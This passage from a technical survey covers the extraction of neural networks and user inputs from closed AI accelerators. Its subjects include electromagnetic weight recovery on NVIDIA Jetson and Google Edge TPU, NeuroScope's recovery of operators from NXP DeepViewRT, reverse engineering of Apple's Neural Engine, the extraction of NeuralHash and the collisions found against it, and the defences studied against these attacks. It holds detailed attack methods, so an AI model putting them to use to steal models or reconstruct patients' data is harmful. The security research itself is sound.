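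These are small parts of a network with millions of weights, and Horvath and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to extract them all. In a talk on the attack, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) estimated that extracting a network of five million weights would cost $50,000 to $60,000, at five minutes of GPU time per weight. One GPU would need about 48 years, though an attacker can divide the work among many. The estimate implies that each GPU costs only about 13 cents an hour. A thief would probably pay this total only for a model that was expensive to train and hard to imitate by querying it.

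The estimate fits the older board better than the newer one. In the 8-bit format, the Orin Nano multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds the products to the total in a single instruction, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations. Horvath and colleagues avoided this in the first layer by using images with only one channel. In a separate test on a single fully connected layer, they set three of every four inputs to zero. Deeper in a network, the attacker cannot set a layer's inputs directly. They propose searching for images that happen to produce the necessary zeros, but have not shown that this works in practice.

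NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access. Later research targets more powerful parts of the GPU. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacks networks with measurements taken both near the chip and farther away. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes *Kraken* as extending weight extraction to Tensor Cores, the units NVIDIA designed for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks.

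### Recovering what the user put in

The same emissions can expose the user's data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues (2026) present an attack that reconstructs images from the Edge TPU's signal while the chip processes them. In this profiled attack, the attacker first collects recordings for known images, then uses them to train a second network that generates an image from a recording. They report that the attack worked for several network architectures on the chip.

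To recover an input such as a medical image, an attacker has to be near the device while the patient is being examined. This is harder than stealing the model, which a thief can do by buying a device and measuring it at home for weeks. The attack harms the patient, who may not know which chip the machine contains.

Related attacks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a developer can reconfigure, support the finding that inputs leak. *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) describes attacks that recovered images and sound using voltage sensors inside the chip instead of an external probe. Meyers, who also co-wrote the Edge TPU study, found that the attacks worked on different copies of the hardware and under varying conditions.

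Open-source software also leaks information this way. Alhalawani and colleagues attacked a small language model running on a Raspberry Pi 5 with the open-source program llama.cpp. From the processor's emissions, they identified which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", the model was producing, with 97.2% accuracy. They had trained the attack on more than 1,600 recordings of each word, with the processor's speed fixed and the word always in the same position. For words outside the training set, the attack ranked the correct word in its top 100 of about 128,000 possibilities in 67% of cases. Reading llama.cpp's source code helped them find the step that leaks, but hiding the code would not change the processor's emissions.

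### Defences and their cost

Kurian and colleagues suggest several ways to disrupt TPUXtract but did not test them. The chip could perform meaningless operations between layers, run other work at the same time, or change the order of the layers between runs. Any of these could stop the recordings from matching the candidates.

Horvath and colleagues list several countermeasures against weight recovery, including shielding, added noise, shuffling the order of multiplications, and masking, which combines the real values with random ones during the computation. They say all their countermeasures add expense or slow the computation. One with less overhead is to start the running total at the filter's bias, a constant that the network would otherwise add at the end. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together. This works for the Jetson Nano's 16-bit format, but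 not for the 8-bit one, which stores biases in a different format from the running total.

*No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind TPUXtract, provides the best measurements of a defense's overhead. The defense trains several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights, and chooses one at random on every run. An attacker who averages many recordings therefore mixes signals from different sets of weights. The Edge TPU cannot selectively skip computations, so for a convolution it computes every version, multiplies the chosen version's result by one and the others by zero, and adds them up.

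That makes the defence slow. Protecting only the first two layers of an EfficientNet, with three versions of each, increased the time per image from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds. Two smaller networks with every layer protected took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long to run. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points.

The researchers measured the remaining leak with a t-test, a standard statistical test that here compares recordings made with one fixed input against recordings made with random inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. In 100,000 recordings of a two-layer network that reads handwritten digits, using two versions of each layer cut the second layer's peak score from 312 to 101. Using eight versions trained to differ as much as possible brought most of that layer's scores below 4.5, but the peak stayed slightly above.

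The stronger setting looks better partly because the researchers tested it with only 20,000 recordings. If nothing else changes, the score grows with the square root of the number of recordings, so five times as many would more than double it. Horvath and colleagues collected up to 20 million in their attack on the Jetson Nano. A score near 4.5 after 20,000 recordings therefore shows that an attack would take longer, but it doesn't show that the weights are safe.

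The defence does little for users' privacy. In the two-version test, the first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152, which the researchers attribute to leakage from the input itself. They assume that the attacker knows the network's structure, so the defence isn't meant to stop TPUXtract.

Its design is awkward partly because the platform is closed. Shuffling and masking require control over the individual operations the chip performs, which on the Edge TPU normally only Google's compiler provides. A developer who wants to protect a model therefore has to rely on the training process and the supported operators, while an attacker with a probe needs only the unmodified compiler.

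## NXP DeepViewRT: identifying operators from their inputs and outputs

An analyst who can make a runtime fall back to the CPU can learn a network's structure without measuring the chip's emissions. Wu and colleagues' tool, NeuroScope, reads each operator's input and output from memory and uses these values to identify the operators in the network.

NeuroScope was tested on DeepViewRT, a closed product that NXP supplied for several of its chips. NXP's *i.MX Machine Learning User's Guide* (2022) calls DeepViewRT "proprietary" and describes how it runs models in the RTM format. According to NXP's *eIQ® Inference with DeepViewRT™*, the product came from an exclusive partnership with Au-Zone Technologies. DeepViewRT is an interpreter, so its machine code doesn't reveal the structure of the network it runs. NeuroScope recovers that structure without decoding the RTM file.

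### Why the file format doesn't matter

An operator is a mathematical function, so it computes the same result on any chip, apart from small rounding differences. ReLU turns −2, 3, −1, 5 into 0, 3, 0, 5 whichever company wrote the code, so anyone who sees both lists can identify the operator.

A convolution is harder to recognise, because memory holds only a row of numbers. Eight numbers could be a 2×2×2 block or a 4×2 table, and the analyst doesn't know the weights or settings either. The size of the output is a clue. For a square image:

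output width = (input width − filter width + 2 × padding) ÷ stride + 1

Padding is the number of blank pixels added on each side, stride is how many pixels the filter moves at a time, and the division rounds down. With a stride of 2, a 3×3 filter with padding of 1 and a 5×5 filter with padding of 2 both turn a 224-pixel-wide image into one 112 pixels wide. The analyst can tell the two filters apart only by their output values, which depend on a wider patch of the image when the filter is larger.

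There are too many combinations of dimensions, settings and weights to check one by one, so Wu and colleagues trained neural networks to infer an operator and its settings from its input and output values.

### From a running program to a list of operators

The analyst first has to make the runtime use the CPU. Wu and colleagues did this by removing the library that communicates with the accelerator, or by editing a configuration file, as they did for DeepViewRT. NXP's guide documents an easier way, which is to pass 0 for the CPU instead of 1 for the NPU in the command that starts DeepViewRT's model server.

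NeuroScope then searches the runtime's machine code for functions with deeply nested loops and instructions that process several numbers at once, both typical of neural network arithmetic. It runs the model in a debugger and keeps the functions that the program calls. This search depends more on the programmers' style than the later steps do. For example, a ReLU written as a single pass through memory would not have the nested loops that NeuroScope looks for.

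Next, the tool records which memory addresses each function's loops read and write, and groups neighbouring addresses. It takes the largest group of written addresses as the output and the largest group of read addresses as the input. If two groups of read addresses are equally large, it treats them as two inputs, as in an addition.

The rule for inputs is hard to apply to convolutions, which also read their weights. Wu and colleagues say that weights usually take up less memory than inputs. But in the last layers of ResNet-18, one of their test networks, a convolution has about 2.4 million weights and only 25,000 input values. The rule as they describe it would identify the weights as the input, and they don't explain how NeuroScope avoids this.

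NeuroScope links two operators when one writes its output to a memory buffer and a later one reads its input from there. TPUXtract's users have to guess many of these connections.

Wu and colleagues generated their own examples to train the networks that identify operators. For each of 12 operator types, a program chose random dimensions, settings and weights, then calculated the output for a random input. It made 100,000 input-output pairs per type. The researchers used 80% of the 1.2 million pairs for training and the rest for validation and testing. Since the examples don't come from any manufacturer's compiler or chip, the same trained networks can work on different runtimes.

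The classifier reads the input numbers and then the output numbers in sequence. It combines the features it extracts with simple statistics, such as the mean of each list, the number of zeros and the ratio between the lists' lengths. The number of zeros helps distinguish a plain convolution from one with ReLU built in.

After the classifier identifies the operator, separate networks estimate each of its settings, such as filter size and stride. NeuroScope can deduce some settings without these networks. For example, the number of channels entering a convolution equals the number of filters in the previous convolution. The tool repeats the identification for ten different inputs and uses the most common result.

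### Results on known networks

With the statistics, the classifier identified 98.13% of the synthetic test examples correctly, compared with 88.71% without them. For plain convolutions, the statistics raised accuracy from 82.61% to 99.09%. The classifier was least accurate on the two kinds of pooling, at about 91% each, mostly because it confused them with each other.

Wu and colleagues then tested the full method on two boards, using networks whose structure they knew. NXP's i.MX RT1050 has no operating system or accelerator, while Texas Instruments' SK-TDA4VM runs Linux and has an NPU. For each network, they collected data from 1,000 inputs and divided it into 100 groups of ten. They counted a trial as a success only if the recovered structure matched the original exactly.

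| Network | NXP i.MX RT1050 | TI SK-TDA4VM |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (handwritten digits) | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 (photographs) | 92% | 99% |
| Char-RNN (text) | not supported by the runtime | 100% |
| LSTM-MNIST (handwritten digits) | not supported by the runtime | 100% |

These percentages measure how consistently NeuroScope classifies operators in the four networks tested, not how often it would succeed on a new one. The slow search for functions and buffers ran once for each network on each board, and all 100 trials reused its results. The search succeeded in all six cases, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Only the four cases on the Texas Instruments board tested whether the analyst could force a network off an accelerator.

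In all the failed trials, the classifier confused average pooling with max pooling. On the NXP board, it recognised ResNet-18's average pooling from a single input 85.9% of the time. At that rate, taking the most common answer from ten randomly grouped inputs should fail in fewer than 1% of trials, but 8% failed. Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference. An analyst could easily check a doubtful pooling layer by hand, since the maximum and the average of four numbers are usually different.

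### The closed-source model

For the harder test, Wu and colleagues took an image classifier that came with DeepViewRT for the i.MX 8M Plus, a Linux-based chip with an NPU. They had neither its source code nor the original network. The program's labels matched those of ImageNet, a standard photo collection, so its purpose was clear from the start.

NeuroScope recovered 58 operators. Wu and colleagues describe them as pairs of a convolution and a ReLU, followed by average pooling and softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities. They conclude that the network's structure is identical to that of MobileNet v2, but acknowledge that they couldn't fully verify this. In their introduction, they nevertheless list the network among those that NeuroScope successfully recovered.

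The description fits MobileNet v1 better than MobileNet v2. Without the pooling and softmax, 56 operators remain, or 28 pairs. MobileNet v1 has 28 layers with weights, nearly all followed by ReLU. MobileNet v2 has 52 convolutions before its final layer, and 17 of them are not followed by ReLU. It also has ten additions, which the description doesn't mention.

The description may just be imprecise, but NXP's examples also point to the older network. The image-labelling commands for DeepViewRT in NXP's 2022 guide all load MobileNet v1 files. NXP's *eIQ Toolkit for i.MX RT1170 DeepViewRT Getting Started Lab*, written for a different board, also uses MobileNet v1 in its default example. Neither document shows which network was in the program Wu and colleagues analysed.

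The method may also be less accurate for filter counts absent from its training data. The synthetic convolutions had filter counts that were powers of two, up to 256, whereas MobileNet v2 has layers with 24, 96 and 1,280 filters. The networks that estimate settings can return numbers that were not in the training data, but Wu and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for such cases.

The researchers could have tested NeuroScope by converting a public MobileNet v2 to NXP's format, running it in DeepViewRT and comparing the recovered structure with the one recovered from the original model. This would have shown whether NeuroScope could recover a MobileNet v2 from this runtime, though it would not have proved that the original model was one.

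### Using the structure to fool the model

Wu and colleagues offered indirect evidence instead. If the recovered structure was useful, it should help an attacker make adversarial images, which contain small changes that cause a model to mislabel them. An attacker who lacks the model's weights can make such images for a substitute model and hope that they also fool the original. This tends to work better when the two models are similar.

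The researchers ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through the DeepViewRT model and recorded its output scores. They then trained a pretrained MobileNet v2 further to imitate those scores and used it to create adversarial images. For comparison, they repeated the process with a pretrained ResNet-50, a larger network with a different structure, to represent an attacker who didn't know the DeepViewRT model's structure.

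| DeepViewRT model's accuracy when attacked with | No attack | Changes up to 0.01 | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v2 (recovered structure) | 74.4% | 61.2% | 37.6% | 23.0% |
| ResNet-50 (different structure) | 74.4% | 63.8% | 49.9% | 35.6% |

With changes limited to 0.1, the attack using the recovered structure reduced the model's accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, about one and a half times as much as the other attack. With changes limited to 0.01, it reduced accuracy by only 2.6 points more than the other attack. If the limit applies to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, as is common, 0.1 allows changes of about 25 out of 255 brightness levels, which people can often notice.

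It is unclear how much of the advantage came from knowing the structure, because the two substitutes also differed in size and pretrained weights. ResNet-50 was also the only wrong guess that Wu and colleagues tried. A better comparison would include several other small networks, such as MobileNet v1. If one of them worked as well as MobileNet v2, the attacker would need to know only the model's general family.

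The experiment can't confirm that the model was a MobileNet v2, because a closely related network could also have produced the advantage. An attacker might not need NeuroScope to find such a network. MobileNets are an obvious guess for an image classifier on a small device, and anyone who can submit pictures can test which of several public networks produces the most effective attacks.

An attacker who also recovered the weights would not need a substitute model. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* describes a tool that converts compiled TensorFlow Lite models back into a form that attackers can use directly to craft adversarial images. The tool starts from a public file format, but DeepViewRT's models don't use one.

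### Recovering the weights

NeuroScope does not recover weights, but Wu and colleagues suggest how it could. An analyst could find the weights in memory the same way as the inputs and outputs. The main uncertainty is their order, since a runtime may rearrange them for speed. The analyst could run the operator with the weights in each plausible order and check whether the result matches the recorded output.

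An analyst may be able to recover the weights more directly by solving linear equations, because each output of a convolution is a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights and one constant, so there are 28 unknowns. If the output is 112 pixels wide and high, a single photograph gives 12,544 equations. ReLU removes some of these, because a zero reveals only that the sum was not positive, and rounding to 8 bits makes the solution approximate. Deeper layers have more unknowns and smaller outputs, but the analyst can run more photographs. Wu and colleagues did not try this, so their results don't show how well it would work on a whole network.

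CPU fallback therefore probably exposes the weights as well as the structure that NeuroScope recovers. Keeping the file format secret does little to protect weights once a runtime performs each operator separately in readable memory.

### Transformers and locked devices

NeuroScope can't identify the building blocks of transformers, the networks behind language models. Wu and colleagues estimate that adding a new operator would take one or two days, mostly to generate examples and retrain the classifier. The gap matters more now than when they wrote, because NXP's *i.MX Machine Learning User's Guide* (2026) lists text generation among the main uses of its software.

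The method also needs a debugger. On Linux, NeuroScope uses ptrace, a standard function that lets one program inspect another. On a board without an operating system, the analyst must connect a hardware debugger to the chip. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that disabling both ptrace and hardware debugging would stop their tool. They suggest that an analyst might then modify the firmware or run it in an emulator, but they tested neither approach. Both would require at least a readable copy of the firmware.

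Obfuscation would not change an operator's inputs and outputs, but it could make the functions and buffers harder to find. Wu and colleagues did not test this either.

Later research has gone further on some of these points, though not for closed interpreters like DeepViewRT. *NeuroDeX* (2025) combines a language model with dynamic analysis, but it works on networks compiled to machine code.

### Runtimes without a CPU fallback

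NeuroScope depends most on CPU fallback. Wu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's TensorRT doesn't offer it on Jetson boards. They propose monitoring traffic between the CPU and the accelerator instead, but have not built this. Such monitoring could still miss intermediate results if the accelerator runs several operators at once and doesn't send those results to the CPU.

*Tessera* (2026) reports a simpler way to get weights from a Jetson, whose CPU and GPU share memory. A program with administrator rights found the physical addresses of the weights in ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and a small transformer, and copied the weights without error. This method avoids two of NeuroScope's limits, since it needs no CPU fallback and works on a transformer.

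However, the researchers had loaded the models through PyTorch, an open framework that let them look up where each layer's weights were. Someone attacking a model in TensorRT would first have to find the weights and work out their order. The researchers also already knew the models' structure, which the copied numbers don't describe.

NXP's 2026 guide no longer lists DeepViewRT among its supported engines. In October 2025, when a user asked on NXP's support forum how to install it on the chip that Wu and colleagues had studied (sunghyun96, *i.MX8M Plus*), support staff replied that the company had removed it. They recommended TensorFlow Lite, with an add-on that sends operators to the NPU. Products already sold may still use DeepViewRT, but a developer who follows NXP's advice now ships a model in a public format. An analyst can read the operators directly from that file, without NeuroScope.

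NXP's newer Neutron accelerators work more like the Edge TPU. NXP's *Neutron Converter* describes a tool that takes a TensorFlow Lite file and merges as many operators as possible into blocks, which the accelerator runs without help from the CPU. Only unsupported operators stay in their original form. If the accelerator supports the entire network, an application can omit the general library, but NXP's *eIQ Neutron-S* states that "no CPU fallback is possible" in that case.

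In *IMX95 NeutronGraph executed by XNNPACK*, a developer, sben, posted an error log in which TensorFlow Lite tried to run one of these blocks on the CPU and stopped because it didn't recognise the converted operation. An analyst who disabled the accelerator would run into the same problem. NXP says it merges operators to reduce the overhead of communication between the CPU and the accelerator, so any protection against NeuroScope is a side effect.

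NXP's converter could still help an analyst learn the new format. It can print the accelerator's commands as text, export the weights separately, and stop merging operators so that each one gets its own block. These options would let an analyst compile small networks and compare the results, as de Azambuja did for the Edge TPU, but they don't unpack someone else's finished model.

That comparison would be harder on the larger Neutron-S accelerators. NXP warns that converting the same network twice can produce slightly different commands, especially in the memory addresses, because several searches for the best arrangement run at once and any of them may finish first. An analyst would have to convert each network several times to separate these accidental differences from meaningful ones.

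## Apple Neural Engine: mapping a chip with no published instruction set

Apple offers no equivalent of NXP's converter, which can print an accelerator's commands as text, and macOS runs a program on the Neural Engine only if Apple's software has compiled and signed it. Even so, Bryngelson's study of the engine, which reached its third edition in October 2026, is probably the fullest public account of any closed accelerator. It covers the chip's arithmetic, compiler, program format, driver and firmware.

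### Four ways of studying the engine

Core ML relies on Espresso, a private Apple library that compiles networks and sends them to the engine. Bryngelson found that an ordinary program can call Espresso directly, without an entitlement (a permission that Apple grants to particular programs). Core ML is a poor tool for experiments because it hides which processor it chooses. An analyst who calls Espresso directly knows that the engine ran the calculation, and can time it and check the result.

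This route still depends on Apple's compiler. The analyst describes a network in Apple's intermediate language, a text format that lists operators. A system service compiles the description and signs the result, and the kernel driver checks the signature before it loads the program. The analyst can run anything the compiler will produce, but can't change a single instruction and observe the effect, which Hotz's assembler makes possible on the Edge TPU.

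Bryngelson also decompiled Apple's runtime, compiler, driver and firmware, turning their machine code back into something like source code. The compiler alone came to 4.1 million lines.

Decompiled code doesn't show values that exist only while a program runs, so Bryngelson added live instrumentation. Hardware counters measured the energy used, the data moved to and from memory, and the clock speed. On an M1 Mac, a tracing tool recorded calls to functions in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The tool monitored more than 100,000 points, about 1,800 of them in the engine's driver.

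The simplest technique was to write a network with a single operation, compile it for a particular chip and run it. If the compiler rejected the network, its error message usually gave the reason.

In *Appendix E. Provenance*, Bryngelson labels the study's claims by the evidence behind them. A "measured" claim comes from a test on a named chip. In one such test, the M1 added 16,000 ones and got exactly 16,000. A 16-bit running total would have stalled near 2,000, so the chip must add at a higher precision than it multiplies. A "decompile-derived" claim, such as the list of firmware commands, comes from reading Apple's code. A "predicted" claim comes from a model or one of the compiler's tables, and no test on a chip has confirmed it yet. Most claims about which operations the M3 and M4 can run are predictions, because Bryngelson ran most tests on the M1 and M5 and some on the M2.

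### What Apple's software gave away

The compiler translates networks into operations from an internal set of 97. Apple's public conversion tools never produce some of these. One performs a whole attention step, the central calculation in a language model, which the tools always break into smaller operations.

The same compiler can produce programs for 28 versions of the engine, from the A11 to the A18 and the M1 to the M5. It reads each version's limits from a table, and Bryngelson extracted all 28 tables on a single M1. An outsider can therefore learn what Apple's compiler assumes about a particular chip without owning that chip.

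Apple distributes the M1 engine's firmware unencrypted. The firmware is a small operating system that receives commands from the Mac and schedules work on the engine. Bryngelson found an ordered list of 93 command names, plus an entry for an invalid command. Checks in the code showed the limits on many of the commands' fields, such as a maximum of 32 buffer addresses in one type of request.

The compiled program is a file in a slightly altered version of the Mac's standard executable format. Once Bryngelson changed its first four bytes to the standard ones, ordinary analysis tools could open it. The file lists the network's inputs and outputs by name, describes how each is laid out in memory, and records the compiler's version and settings.

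The compiled file also contains the weights. Bryngelson decoded the compiled form of a single layer that multiplies 64 numbers by a 64×64 identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged. The matrix has 4,096 two-byte weights, all zero except for the 64 ones on the diagonal. The file's weight section was 8,192 bytes long and contained exactly 64 copies of the 16-bit code for 1.0, spread over 16 blocks of 512 bytes.

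In a second sample, the file's symbol table labelled each block of weights with the number of the hardware unit that uses it. These labels help considerably in putting the weights back in order, which is one of the remaining problems on the Edge TPU. Both samples are tiny, and a large network may store its weights in one of several compressed forms that need further decoding. Even so, the engine's private format would probably do little to protect a model's weights from an attacker who could read its compiled file.

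When the Mac loads this file, the driver expands the program into a list of 44-byte records, each of which writes to a hardware register. The records give the locations of the network's buffers to the circuits that move data. A small matrix multiplication needs six to eight records, because the list omits registers that keep their default values. The list is never written to disk and ordinary programs can't see it in memory, so Bryngelson captured it by tracing the kernel.

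### What each technique misses

In *Methodology*, the study's chapter on evidence, Bryngelson sets out what each kind of observation can and can't show.

| Technique | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Decompiling | Code, file formats, lists of commands and registers | Values that the software calculates while running |
| Hardware counters | Total energy, memory traffic and clock speed during repeated runs | The timing of individual operations |
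| Tracing from an ordinary program | The order of operations and the requests to the driver | The expanded program |
| Tracing the kernel | The expanded program and its layout | What each register in it does |
| Compiling and running | What a chip accepts and the numbers it returns | How other generations behave |

Individual hardware registers are the main thing still without names. The Mac assigns them new addresses each time it loads a program, so an address seen in one trace doesn't identify the same register in the next. The firmware doesn't identify them either, because it writes to all of them through one general routine and has no list of their names.

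The missing names would matter more to someone writing a driver or compiler from scratch than to someone who wants to know a network's structure. Bryngelson found names for many of the settings in the compiler's own version of the program, such as the input width and the number of channels, so a reader can find the structure there before the driver expands anything.

Bryngelson has the names, but not the values, of the engine's 24 performance counters for each step of a program. These counters record measurements such as the cycles spent computing or waiting for input. Apple's system service switches them off for other companies' programs. When Bryngelson forced them on, the program failed to load.

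Bryngelson also lists a few questions that, by his account, no outsider can answer. One is the order in which the engine adds the products in a convolution. Its running total is precise enough that any order gives the same result, so no output can reveal the order. This may be too pessimistic, because none of the four techniques measures the chip's emissions. Horvath and colleagues used electromagnetic recordings of NVIDIA's Jetson boards to learn when each weight entered the sum.

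### Why a decoded table is not proof

A three-dimensional convolution moves its filter through depth as well as height and width, which is useful for video and medical scans. The compiler's table for the M1 allows filters up to 16 layers deep, and the part of the compiler that reads the intermediate language recognises the operation. An analyst who had only decompiled the software could reasonably conclude that the engine runs three-dimensional convolutions.

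The compiler does not generate instructions for the engine by any route Bryngelson could test. It reaches the stage where it should generate them and stops with a "not implemented" error, for every version of the chip. Bryngelson therefore counts an operation as supported only after compiling and running it.

The study is less consistent about Apple's own route through Core ML. According to one chapter, Core ML sends three-dimensional convolutions to the CPU or the graphics processor, so no program can run them on the engine. But the list of open questions includes these convolutions among the features that Apple's authorised route might reach. The first account seems more likely, because an entitlement wouldn't supply code that the compiler lacks.

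The tables can also understate what a chip does. One operation finds the position of the largest number in a whole block of data. The compiler's rules for the intermediate language require an A15 or later for this operation, and the M1 rejects it. But it runs correctly on the M1 if the analyst describes the layer in a lower-level format that the compiler also accepts.

The M1's compiler accepts sorting when it checks a network but doesn't generate code for it. The compiler also contains a detailed design for splitting one calculation across several connected chips, but the functions that would set up the hardware stop with an error on every version. Of the 187 operations in the intermediate language, about 108 run on the M1, and 37 don't run on any chip from the M1 to the M5.

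Advertised speeds also need checking. Apple says the M4's engine performs 38 trillion operations a second. In *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 2*, a developer known as maderix measured about 19 trillion with 16-bit numbers and almost the same with 8-bit ones. The developer concludes that Apple got its figure by doubling the 16-bit speed, an industry convention, even though the chip converts 8-bit weights to 16 bits before using them.

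Bryngelson's results only partly agree with maderix's. On the M1, an 8-bit convolution ran about 1.4 times as fast as a 16-bit one, which Bryngelson attributes to a mode that does two 8-bit multiplications at once. On the M5, 8-bit weights helped only when the engine was waiting for data from memory, which fits maderix's explanation. A "measured" label is good evidence for a speed, but the explanation for that speed may still be wrong or apply to only one chip.

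### The M1 with lowered security and the M5 as sold

Bryngelson traced the kernel on an M1 development machine with its boot security lowered. Mac owners can lower this setting, unlike iPhone owners, so someone trying to steal a model could repeat the experiment on their own Mac. The experiment shows little about what an ordinary app could see on someone else's computer.

The M5 ran in its normal configuration, with System Integrity Protection switched on. This setting stops even an administrator from tampering with protected parts of macOS. Bryngelson therefore treats the M5 as the better guide to the engine's security. Programs could still call Espresso without an entitlement. All ten of Bryngelson's predictions about the newer chip were correct.

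The M5 also isolates the engine's work more strictly by running networks inside an exclave, a protected component that can use only the memory assigned to it. The M1's driver already contained much of the code for this, but the functions that other software would call did nothing. Someone who decompiled only the M1's software would have found the feature's name and design but could not have seen it work.

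Apple has therefore hidden more of the running program on newer chips, but researchers can still study the compiler. Bryngelson used one copy of it to compile the same convolution and matrix multiplication for all five generations from the M1 to the M5, then compared the results. The positions and sizes of fields change between generations. A tool that reads M1 programs would need adjusting for the M5, but its author could do that without tracing a running M5.

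On the M1, Bryngelson also found that one program could detect when another was using the engine. The engine runs one job at a time, so a competing program has to wait. A tiny test calculation took about 152 microseconds when the engine was otherwise idle and 355 when another program kept it busy. The delay barely changed with the size of the other program's work, so it reveals when someone runs a model but very little about which model it is. In 9,000 checks with three programs sharing the engine, none received another's data.

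### How much work it took

*ANEForge* (Bryngelson, 2026), a paper on software for programming the engine directly, compares several smaller projects that preceded the study. In 2020 and 2021, Hotz's tinygrad project worked out the compiled file format and how to reach the driver, although it had to patch the system's entitlement check to do so. Yoon's Linux driver for the engine, which Bryngelson dates to 2022, converts programs that Apple's compiler has already produced, so Yoon didn't need to know how to generate them. Kumaresan's Orion (2026) runs and trains language models on the engine and represents them with 27 operations.

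Each of these developers needed to map only enough of the chip for one purpose and relied on Apple's software for much of the rest. Bryngelson's map is far more complete, but it is also the work of one researcher, who had no outside funding. Bryngelson did the reverse engineering and used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to help write and edit the text.

The M4 project relied on AI more directly. *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 1* (zdw, 2026), a Hacker News thread from the start of March, links to maderix's first article and quotes its explanation that "we" means maderix and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 working together. The pair found a way to run programs on the M4's engine without Core ML. maderix then measured the engine's speed and power use, and planned to train a network on it, which Apple doesn't support.

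Others could build on the results quickly. In Hacker News' *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 1*, a copy of the same discussion, the user vdivyanshu reported moving part of a small language model's training onto the engine in about six hours. Because vdivyanshu started from maderix's code, the six hours better reflect the labour needed after publication than before it.

A commenter who had worked on Apple's Xcode team said that Apple goes to great lengths to make such software hard to understand, and that a company can do much more than remove function names when it builds a program. Apple doesn't seem to have taken every such step here, since Bryngelson relied heavily on names and error messages that Apple had left in the compiler, driver and firmware.

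Other commenters objected that nobody may have checked the AI's findings by hand. At least one of the M4 results needs rechecking. maderix found that multiplying two matrices became slower when their width rose from 2,048 to 4,096, and estimated from this that the engine has about 32 MB of fast memory. Bryngelson gives the largest block of data that stays in fast memory as about 2 MB on the M1 and 4.7 MB on the M5. A single matrix of width 2,048 takes up 8 MB, more than either figure. maderix and Bryngelson didn't measure quite the same thing, but the M4 would have to be very different from the M1 and M5 for both to be right. A slowdown between two widely spaced sizes could easily have another cause.

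Secrecy may deter legitimate developers more than it deters analysts. Bryngelson warns that any macOS update could break the direct route to the engine, which is tolerable in research but not in a product. Draw Things, which makes an image-generation app, considered a private interface but decided the risk wasn't justified. Its *Making Apple Neural Engine work in a custom inference stack* describes how the company instead used Core ML for selected calculations and reached about 22 trillion operations a second.

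### NeuralHash: a model taken from system files

In August 2021, Apple announced a system that would check photographs on iPhones for known images of child sexual abuse. It relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that reduces a picture to a 96-bit number called a hash. Resized or compressed copies of a photograph should produce the same or nearly the same hash, and different photographs should produce different hashes.

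Within weeks, a pseudonymous developer called Asuhariet Ygvar had extracted the network. Ygvar found NeuralHash in iOS versions as early as 14.3, "hidden under obfuscated class names", and identified the network as a MobileNetV3. Ygvar converted it to ONNX, an open format for neural networks, and rebuilt the rest of the algorithm in Python, so anyone could run NeuralHash on an ordinary Linux computer.

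Ygvar published only instructions for extracting the model, but the files were easy to get. Ghostly Rose, who was experimenting with the model in Wolfram's software, pointed out that every up-to-date Apple computer had the weights in an ordinary system folder. They were also in the disk images that Apple distributes for iPhones. Apple had stored the network in a higher-level format that still described its operators, so Ygvar could convert it without knowing anything about the Neural Engine's instruction set.

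The copy's hashes could differ by a few bits from those made on an iPhone, according to the project's notes, quoted in Hacker News' *Convert Apple NeuralHash model for CSAM Detection to ONNX* (2021). NeuralHash has more than 200 layers, and small rounding differences between processors build up across them. Hashes varied in the same way between Apple's own devices, so this hardly made the copy less useful.

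Collisions, which are pairs of different images with the same hash, appeared within about a day of the public posting. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, records that Ygvar created the code repository on 15 August. OSNews dates the posting to Tuesday, 17 August, and names Cory Cornelius as the person who produced a collision. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision (2021)* quotes a press report that puts the posting on Wednesday and the collision only hours later.

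Making one image's hash match another's is much easier with the network in hand. An attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the hash, then adjust the image step by step until the hashes match. On 19 August, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two pairs of ImageNet images whose hashes matched without any adjustment.

Apple replied that Ygvar had analysed an earlier version than the one it would use in the final system. That may have limited what the collisions showed about the final system, but Apple didn't dispute in its reply that the model on people's devices was genuine, or explain why a later version stored in the same way would be harder to extract.

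Observers disagreed about how much the collisions mattered. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, argued that Apple seemed never to have considered how attackers would treat the system as a whole. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* called the collision unsurprising and concluded that it changed little. Both can be right, because designers who expect collisions can add further checks before anyone acts on a match, though those checks would not keep the network private.

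Core ML's design makes this kind of exposure hard to avoid. The device chooses whether each part of a network runs on the CPU, GPU or Neural Engine, so Apple has to supply a description that suits all three. The device later compiles that description for the engine. An unencrypted model is therefore exposed before it is converted to the engine's secret format, unlike a model on the Edge TPU. Apple already offered encryption to app developers, but it left NeuralHash's weights where anyone with a Mac could copy them.

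## NVIDIA data-centre GPUs: from exposed bus traffic to confidential computing

A server sends a neural network to its GPU over a connection called the PCIe bus. NVIDIA's GPUs could not protect this traffic until the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded the traffic of older cards and rebuilt complete networks from it, including the weights. They did this even though CUDA (NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs), the driver and the command format were all unpublished.

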